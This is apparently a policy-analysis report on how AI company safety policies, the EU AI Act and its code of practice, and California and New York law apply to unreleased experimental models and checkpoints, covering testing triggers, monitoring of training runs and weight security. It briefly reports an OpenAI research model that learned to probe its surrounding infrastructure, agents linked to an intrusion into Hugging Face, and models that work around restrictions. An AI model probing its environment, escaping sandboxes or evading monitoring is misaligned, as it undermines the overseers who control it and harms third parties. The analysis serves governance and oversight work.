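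The study's appendix lists four undisclosed internal models, one from 2022 and three from the second half of 2026. Anthropic surely trained many more in those years, and most would have been too small or too weak to matter. Nobody outside the company can say how many were large and capable enough to matter. Outsiders could not work this out from the share of computing used for experiments, because a large share could go to thousands of tiny runs or a few enormous ones.

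The number of experiments is probably growing. Researchers told METR that Anthropic had offered internal rewards for giving adventurous ideas to AI agents, and that staff now gave agents ten research ideas at once to see which worked. Some of these ideas may produce models that no person has examined closely, though others may not require any training.

A useful record would cover every run above a modest size, including runs that extend an existing model. For each run, the developer would note its purpose, the computation used (including any inherited from the starting model), its checkpoints' scores on a common index, who could use the checkpoints, and whether the weights still exist. The record would make it easy to count the experimental runs that had equalled the best public model of the day and to see how long each checkpoint had existed before anyone tested it.

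Testing every checkpoint in full would take a lot of compute. Model 4 used an average of 2.5 million input tokens per task in ordinary tests and 10 million as a coding agent. But item response theory can estimate a model's ability from a few tests, so a developer could screen many checkpoints with little compute and examine only the strongest. The screening would need to allow for missing post-training, since a pretrained model may do badly on agent tasks that it could soon learn.

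Outside evaluators have already had some of the access needed to check a yearly count of Anthropic's experimental runs at flagship level. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study between March and June in which METR staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices to use its internal tools but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could publish a yearly count without giving up its right to require redactions, and the count would give competitors little help because it would contain no training methods.

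## When company safety policies require tests and security

AI companies set many of their own safety duties in published policies, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they take when a model has them. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all twelve policies included protections for deployed models. Commitments about development were less common. METR found that Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting the deployment of a dangerous model but not its development.

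A company can tie a safety requirement to an amount of computation, a release, a date or a test score. Anthropic has used all four, so the history of its policy helps show what each one misses.

### Anthropic's first trigger

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test a model every three months, and also after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even if the rise came in the middle of a training run. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. These commitments didn't depend on a release, so a worrying test result could stop a training run before it finished.

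Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. The rise in effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is the rise in computation and A is the rise in algorithmic efficiency. In an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer that triples both gets a ninefold rise in effective compute. Reflection measured A in much the same way on its ladder of small models.

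The difference between raw and effective compute matters for experiments because many of them aim to improve algorithmic efficiency. A researcher who finds a training recipe four times as efficient can train a much stronger model on last year's processors. A rule based on raw compute would not apply to that model, but the 2023 policy, which was based on effective compute, would have.

Effective compute is harder to measure after pretraining. Post-training and better tools can give a model new abilities without making it better at predicting text. The three-month interval gave Anthropic a way to catch those gains.

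### Relying on an earlier model's results

Between tests, Anthropic treated an older model's results as evidence about a newer one. That is reasonable only if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. The 2023 policy provided a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests should still have been below the danger threshold after a sixfold rise in effective compute. The next test came after a fourfold rise, so no model should have crossed the threshold in between.

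The same logic applies to a schedule based on time. If effective compute grows by a factor r each year, the buffer is b and the time between tests is t years, the older result still holds as long as

r^t < b

Suppose that effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration. A sixfold buffer then lasts almost ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, and the same buffer lasts less than five months. A six-month schedule fits well within the buffer at the normal pace but is too slow at the doubled pace. These growth rates are only illustrative, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled makes the faster case plausible.

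A sudden jump in ability is worse, because it can use up the whole buffer at once. Anthropic also acknowledged, in a 2024 review kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had used "empirical observations and rough predictions". Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that it might need proper predictions later.

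Security also needs a margin, because by the time a company discovers that a new checkpoint is too dangerous for its current defences, a thief could already steal it. The defences therefore have to suit the most capable model the company might train before its next test, which may be much more capable than any it has tested.

Even a generous safety margin covers only a model's capabilities, and tests of an earlier model cannot reveal a habit that a later training run creates. OpenAI's research model, for example, had learned during its own reinforcement learning to probe the infrastructure around it.

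### Version 2 and the release process

Anthropic kept the three-month interval for about a year. It missed the interval by three days in 2024 and found that the extra time had improved the tests. It also concluded that the schedule had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rise in effective compute but replaced three months with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer.

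A fair argument against frequent testing is that a shallow test that misses a dangerous ability can be worse than a later, better one, because staff will act on the result.

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was weaker on security. It required Anthropic to upgrade its protections once the company determined, as part of the release process, that a model had reached a capability threshold. By then the weights already existed, and staff might have been using them. If Anthropic couldn't upgrade immediately, the policy obliged it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This was defensible while each model was only a little stronger than the last and security had some margin. But if an experimental model had no release process, nothing would prompt Anthropic to determine whether it had reached a threshold.

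In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard further by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3, its third level of protection, had to withstand. The company reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that help with weapons was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a trick that defeated a public model's safeguards than through theft. That makes sense for a product with millions of users. An experimental model has no public users to trick it, so staff and thieves make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

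The tests were also becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that it had required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold alone.

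### What version 3.4 covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy no longer has a compute trigger. Its main requirement is now that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and protections as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

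Each report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" and that these risks "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

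Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a model could be in use for months before the 30 days begin.

Anthropic must include capability and alignment evaluations for each model that a report covers, so it does not have to test a checkpoint or experimental model outside the report. The company may well do so anyway, but the 2023 policy would have required it to test any model that was far enough ahead in effective compute.

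On paper, security requirements no longer depend on whether a model is released. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include controls on access to weights, for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This threshold depends on what a model can do, so an unreleased model can cross it. For systems capable of automating or dramatically accelerating research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for problems. Those logs could cover experimental runs, depending on what the company considers critical.

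Anthropic recommends a higher security standard for the whole industry than it promises to meet itself. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to protect against attackers as capable as leading states. The company says it cannot commit to this alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

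The commitment to pause has changed for the same reason. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations involving highly capable models: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It may still pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to do so in a close race with less careful rivals.

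When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep it in place or track and report the changes. This less prominent provision may do more for experimental runs than any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on reviewing models before internal deployment, monitoring during training and evaluations, and sandboxing in both. The policy doesn't require monitoring of every training run, but describing the monitoring in a report makes it harder for Anthropic to drop it quietly.

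### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their main protections on what a model can do. The wording below comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, the versions in force in December 2025. Either company may have revised its framework since.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model at Critical opens a new kind of route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls" during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment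 plans".

OpenAI's duty to secure a model's weights can therefore begin long before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also apply other safeguards even if it plans no release. Of the three policies, OpenAI's is the clearest about models that a company does not plan to release. These requirements explain why OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra weeks before the launch.

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" unless the company takes precautions. It has separate sets for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The definition does not mention release, so both checkpoints and products can reach a level. METR found that Google DeepMind is one of eight companies with conditions for halting development.

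A threshold like this has no effect until someone tests the model. METR found that nine of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, addressed when to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Testing "during training" might mean testing every large run or only the runs that lead to a product, and whether an experimental model gets tested depends largely on which meaning applies.

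In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An outside review had found that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the review began.

OpenAI's new rule depends only on capability, so it covers experimental runs and unfinished checkpoints without anyone having to decide whether the company has "deployed" them. Its threshold is fixed at Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, decides whether to include an internal model in a Risk Report by comparing it with the models it has already covered, so its threshold rises each time it publishes a report on a stronger one. As OpenAI's models improve, a growing share of its experiments should fall under the rule, including many that are unremarkable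 for their time.

The rule might not have covered the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because that model may have been weaker than Astra. The rule also doesn't cover pretraining or other training without reinforcement learning. This is probably sensible, since a model that is only learning to predict text has no tools or tasks it could use to cause harm, although someone could still steal it.

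A model may begin a reinforcement learning run below Astra's level and finish above it. To monitor the whole run, OpenAI has to forecast the result or monitor weaker models too. If it waits for a test to confirm that the model has reached that level, it will miss the training that got the model there.

### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes legislation and describes steps the company has taken voluntarily. Two of those steps concern training and internal use. Neither is in version 3.4 of the policy, from July, but Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

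Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

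This trigger applies at the start of training and addresses theft better than any test of a finished model could. Anthropic has not published the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot tell what conditions would have to hold in January for the run to begin, or whether the same standard would apply to a large experimental run.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. At METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, the company gains about 3.3 points on its capability index in six weeks, or two-thirds of its internal models' average lead over its public ones. The delay would be a real sacrifice if it stopped all progress, but it applies only to pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might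 simply have finished pretraining one generation and moved its processors to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out. OpenAI's restriction of Astra seems to have similarly led it to move processors to other work.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The company calls this an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

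Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. He compared it to driving towards a precipice in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from far more powerful AI, the six waits would total only 12 weeks.

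The two-week wait certainly does little to slow the company down. It is more useful for testing, since it is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. However, it also keeps the model away from some of the real work in which worrying behaviour might appear.

It is also unclear when the 14-day wait begins. If it begins only when training ends, a literal reading would let employees use earlier checkpoints for research before then. Anthropic could prevent this by applying the wait to the first checkpoint that exceeds its best existing model.

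### An experimental model with twenty users

Suppose one of these companies trains a model to try out a new method, tests it and finds that it matches the current flagship in every dangerous capability. The company never releases the model, but twenty employees use it for their research.

| Company | Securing the weights | Tests and monitoring | Public risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections, if the model is above the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Compulsory tests only if a Risk Report must cover the model; monitoring as Anthropic has described it in earlier reports | Only if the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, or if it does large-scale autonomous research |
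| OpenAI | Security controls during development at High, with further safeguards at Critical | Monitoring of all its reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, if the flagship is at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | The capability thresholds alone do not require one |
| Google DeepMind | Precautions appropriate to any Critical Capability Level it has reached | Further tests depend on the company's evaluation schedule | The capability levels alone do not require one |

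A model that only matches Anthropic's flagship is less likely to require disclosure, because the company has presumably already analysed the flagship's risks and the model's risks do not "significantly exceed" them. The 14-day wait doesn't apply either, because the model does not advance the frontier. Its weights should still get the same protection as the flagship's, provided that Anthropic applies its thresholds to models that its reports don't cover.

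The new method might change that answer, because Anthropic's condition refers to risks, and two equally capable models can pose very different ones. If the experimental model has had no training in refusals, or has learned to work around restrictions, its risk of misalignment could be much higher than the flagship's. Anthropic would have to report on the model within 30 days of concluding that the risk was much higher. But the policy requires the alignment evaluation that would lead to that conclusion only for models already in scope.

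How employees use the model matters more than how many use it. The model would probably come into a Risk Report if twenty employees used it to run thousands of unsupervised research agents, but would not if they only asked it questions. OpenAI's research model also had only a few human users.

If the flagship is at Critical, OpenAI's policy would require safeguards during the experimental model's development, even though the company had no plans to release it, and under the October rule OpenAI would monitor any further reinforcement learning. If the flagship is only at High, OpenAI must apply security controls to the experimental model, but whether it also needs deployment safeguards depends on whether use by twenty employees counts as deployment. Similarly, if the flagship has reached one of Google DeepMind's levels, so has the equally capable experimental model, and the company needs to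 take precautions.

All these answers depend on the company having tested the model and recognised how capable it was. Without a test, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no score to compare with their thresholds, and Anthropic has not made the determination that starts its 30-day period. The twenty employees might be the first to notice that the experimental model was as good as the flagship, and they would need a reason to tell the safety team.

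## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Anthropic can't rewrite the Act, as it can its own policy, when a commitment no longer seems sensible. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Only these additional duties could apply during training.

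### How a model comes under the Act

The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as first making it available on the Union market. Free and paid releases both count, whether through a chatbot, a programming interface or a download. Release is also part of the definition of a "provider", a body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

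Several provisions exclude some research from the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. The exclusion in Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it covers only AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

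Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

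According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company allocates processors before a large run begins, so it should estimate the run's total compute before starting and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. A company can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

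Of the Act's requirements, the notification duty comes closest to applying at the start of training. But it falls on providers, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company planning an equally large run purely as an experiment would not seem to have to notify.

### Where one model ends and another begins

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the run that builds its general capabilities. According to a footnote, "smaller experimental training runs" may come before the large run, so Reflection's ladder of small models would precede Beam's lifecycle. The Commission treats everything the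 provider does to the model after the large run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The European Commission offers two ways to estimate training computation. One is the rule of thumb behind the estimate for Beam. The other uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each processor's peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the share of that speed actually achieved. Either estimate may be off by up to 30%.

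Deciding which computation to include is harder. As a rule, the provider counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discarded. It may leave out testing, as well as experiments that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The second exclusion made sense when humans read all the results, but it is less clear how it applies when AI agents run the experiments and use the results themselves.

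The provider may also leave out the computation used to train a "parent" model whose skills a new model learns to reproduce, a process called distillation. Beam's pretraining and its agentic expert's reinforcement learning together come to about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the processors worked equally efficiently in both stages. That is close enough to the threshold for a 30% error to determine whether Beam crosses it. But Reflection distilled the final model from its two experts, so it could arguably omit most of their reinforcement learning. A company could even train a very large parent model that it never releases and sell a smaller model distilled from it, whose official total excludes the parent's training. The Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its capabilities.

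Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Lawyers disagree about whether the original developer's own changes can ever produce a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says they "never" do, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) likewise treats developments after the large pretraining run as part of the same life cycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) more cautiously advises both providers and companies further down the chain to consider whether a significant change has created a new model. Its lawyers had seen fine-tuning quickly change what a model could do with far less than a third of the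 original computation.

Orrick's reading better fits the guidelines, under which different stages of development do not count as different models. On this reading, an experimental branch of a marketed model is not a new model, so the company needs no new notification, but its existing duties extend to the branch.

### Tests and security during development

Legal duties to assess risk throughout a model's life do not specify what a company must do on any particular day. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

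Signatories promise to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at "appropriate trigger points". The code suggests defining these by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses when running, and affordances include the tools it can use. Signatories must describe and justify their trigger points in a safety framework.

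This list is good for catching intermediate models. A company could test a checkpoint after every fourfold increase in computation, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required, or before giving it to staff. But the code sets no interval, so a company could instead propose just two tests, one after pretraining and one after post-training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

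The tests can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and again if something seriously undermines that assessment. For most risks and methods, the code considers it appropriate to give evaluators at least 20 business days, twice as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Staff may have been using the model for months by the time the first full assessment is due.

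The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also contains a commitment that applies before release. Signatories may proceed with the "development", marketing or use of a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A bad result halfway through training should therefore stop the run until the company has dealt with the problem. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, within limits, and must justify them.

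The security commitments last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They include:

- a registry of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- encryption, and alerts if somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device;
- sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out;
- limits on which people and software can reach the weights.

A registry might have helped OpenAI find the last running checkpoint of its research model's family sooner in July 2026. The code is also stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Signatories must plan for insider threats, including from senior researchers and the AI models themselves. They must also plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a non-state group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group is much less capable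 than the state attackers at RAND's SL4.

Companies can increase security in stages as a model becomes more capable, and they do not have to secure a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. It also removes most small experiments from the rules without a separate size limit.

### Reusing results from a similar model

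Testing every variant in full would be wasteful, so the code lets a company rely on its work on a "safe reference model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, most of its effort goes into Opus.

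The conditions are fairly strict. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared, or have passed a full assessment that the company has reported to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

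Anthropic's original policy let the company apply an old test result to a stronger model, up to a limit. The code allows this only for models that are about as capable or weaker, so developers don't need to predict how quickly abilities grow. The code also would not let a developer reuse a flagship model's results for an experimental model that scores equally well but has had no training in refusals, because the missing safeguard is a known difference.

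### When the AI Office hears about a model

| Event | What the company owes the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | A notification | Two weeks |
| The company has sent the notification | A safety framework | Confirmed within four weeks, and at least two weeks before marketing; sent within five business days of confirmation |
| The model goes on the market | A Model Report with test results and reasons for accepting the risks | The same day, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report |
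| The model remains among the company's most capable on the market | An updated Model Report | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| The company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | A first incident report | Five days |

The code requires no routine report on what the company has found between the framework and the market launch. A first-time provider that pretrained a larger model as quickly as Reflection pretrained Beam could notify the Commission on the day training began and finish pretraining before its framework was due.

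Each Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. So the AI Office can learn something about a successor from the report on the current flagship. Kwon and Casper point out that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly see any serious incidents and the framework, which is only a "high-level description" of the company's processes.

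The incident rule would have been useful in July 2026. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 19–20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July at the latest. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and was already on sale, so OpenAI could not have avoided reporting by arguing that the research model was outside the Act.

### Three models under these rules

The Commission considers a checkpoint of a model that a company intends to sell in the EU to be an early stage of that model. The company should have notified the Commission before pretraining, and it must secure the weights and test the checkpoint at trigger points it has chosen. It does not have to send the results to the AI Office until launch.

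A company could argue for a narrower reading in which the duties take full effect only at launch, because Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude development before marketing and the company does not become a provider until it markets something. This reading is hard to reconcile with a notification duty that can arise before training has started, or with recital 114, which calls for measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". But it has some merit if the company abandons the model, because the company may then never become that model's provider.

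If the company pretrains a model from scratch to try out a new method and never markets it, the model probably falls outside the Act while it remains an experiment, however capable it is. If the company instead starts from the pretrained model behind one of its products and changes only the post-training, the experiment would fall under the rules, because the Commission interprets "model" broadly. In the code, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards.

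The research model's status under the Act may depend on whether it shares a pretrained model with Sol, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If it does, the research model was arguably a version of a model already on the market. Otherwise, it may have been outside the Act until someone put it to use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been equally dangerous in either case.

The third model stays inside the company but supports a marketed service. The Commission lists this as an example of placing a model on the market, if the model is used in an internal process that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that screens every customer's request for misuse seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a model that helps staff write code does, even if it writes most of the service's code.

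There are two serious readings of whether the Act covers internal models that are less closely tied to a service, and Kwon and Casper favour the wider one. Under Article 3(11), a company can put an AI system into service for its "own use", and recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies normally connect internal models to tools and company data, so most working internal models would qualify. Kwon and Casper also think that Article 2(6)'s exemption for scientific research does not cover speeding up commercial AI development. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and similarly found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release.

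The narrower reading starts from Article 2(1)(a), which covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Recital 97 expressly leaves out purely internal processes, and the Commission's examples include internal use only where it is essential to a service or affects people's rights in the EU. The recital's sentence about systemic risk supports Kwon and Casper's wider reading, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. The narrower reading seems safer to rely on until a court decides. Even the wider reading has a geographical limit, because an American company could keep a model from its European staff and argue that it never put the model into service in the EU.

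### What the AI Office can enforce

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before enforcement could begin. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

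The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, request safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use these powers to learn a good deal about training runs, but only if it knows what to ask for. It will hear about a large run if the model is intended for the market, but it may learn of a large experiment only through an incident, a whistleblower or a reference in another model's report.

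In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package known as the digital omnibus. These would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and would not change the 10^25 presumption or the notification duty. In a statement published with the code, the chairs who led its drafting urged a different change, warning that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

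The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Anthropic has also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, but it is still subject to the Act. Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in some other way, and the European Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

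## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models as developers bring them to market, while California and New York regulate the companies that train them. Both states require large developers to address the risks of models they use only in-house. Their laws should therefore come closer than the AI Act to covering experimental models, but much depends on how the statutes define their terms.

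California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December, after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies most of SB 53's definitions, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

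### Which models and companies count

Both laws apply to "frontier models". The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total:

C = C₀ + M₁ + M₂ + …

where C₀ is the computation for the original training run and each M is the computation for a later material modification.

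Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining a model and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which leaves the model just below the threshold. If a researcher then spends another 10^25 FLOP on an experimental branch, the branch reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model, even though the experiment was fairly small. If the base model is already above the threshold, any experiment on it is above the threshold from the first step.

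A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much computation. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Beam's main training stages used about an eleventh of the threshold amount of computation, so Beam alone would not make Reflection a frontier developer.

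The status of checkpoints is less clear. The definition refers to computation already used, so on a literal reading, a checkpoint 40% of the way through a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is not yet a frontier model. But its developer has been a frontier developer since the run began.

### What triggers each duty

Both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company can send a model to an outside tester without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

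| Trigger | Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Being a large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Yes | Yes |
| Being a large frontier developer | Register with the state | No | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York |
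| Internal use of frontier models | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| A critical safety incident | Report it to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred |

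Every frontier developer's transparency report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The safety framework matters more for experiments because it covers all of a large developer's frontier models, released or not. It must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights", sets capability thresholds and manages risks from internal use. It must also describe how the company reviews its precautions when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither state specifies the precautions, but a company that breaks its published framework commits a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company may weaken its framework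 if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 originally required public disclosure of risk assessments covering internal use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments replaced this disclosure with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

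The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the state's new oversight office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask for more about internal models without another statute. However, New York lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections and covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A popular product will almost inevitably reach New York, but a company could train and test an experimental model entirely elsewhere.

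### Two unreleased experimental models

If a large developer trains an experimental model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it to customers, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report. It must still apply its framework to the model, including any commitments it has made about securing unreleased weights, and must report any critical safety incident.

A company may not have to include the model in its quarterly summary to the state. Both laws define catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the summaries cover only risk from internal use. A company could argue that a model it has only trained, tested and stored is not in use. It also only has to summarise assessments it has made, so if its framework doesn't call for assessing experimental models, it may have nothing to send.

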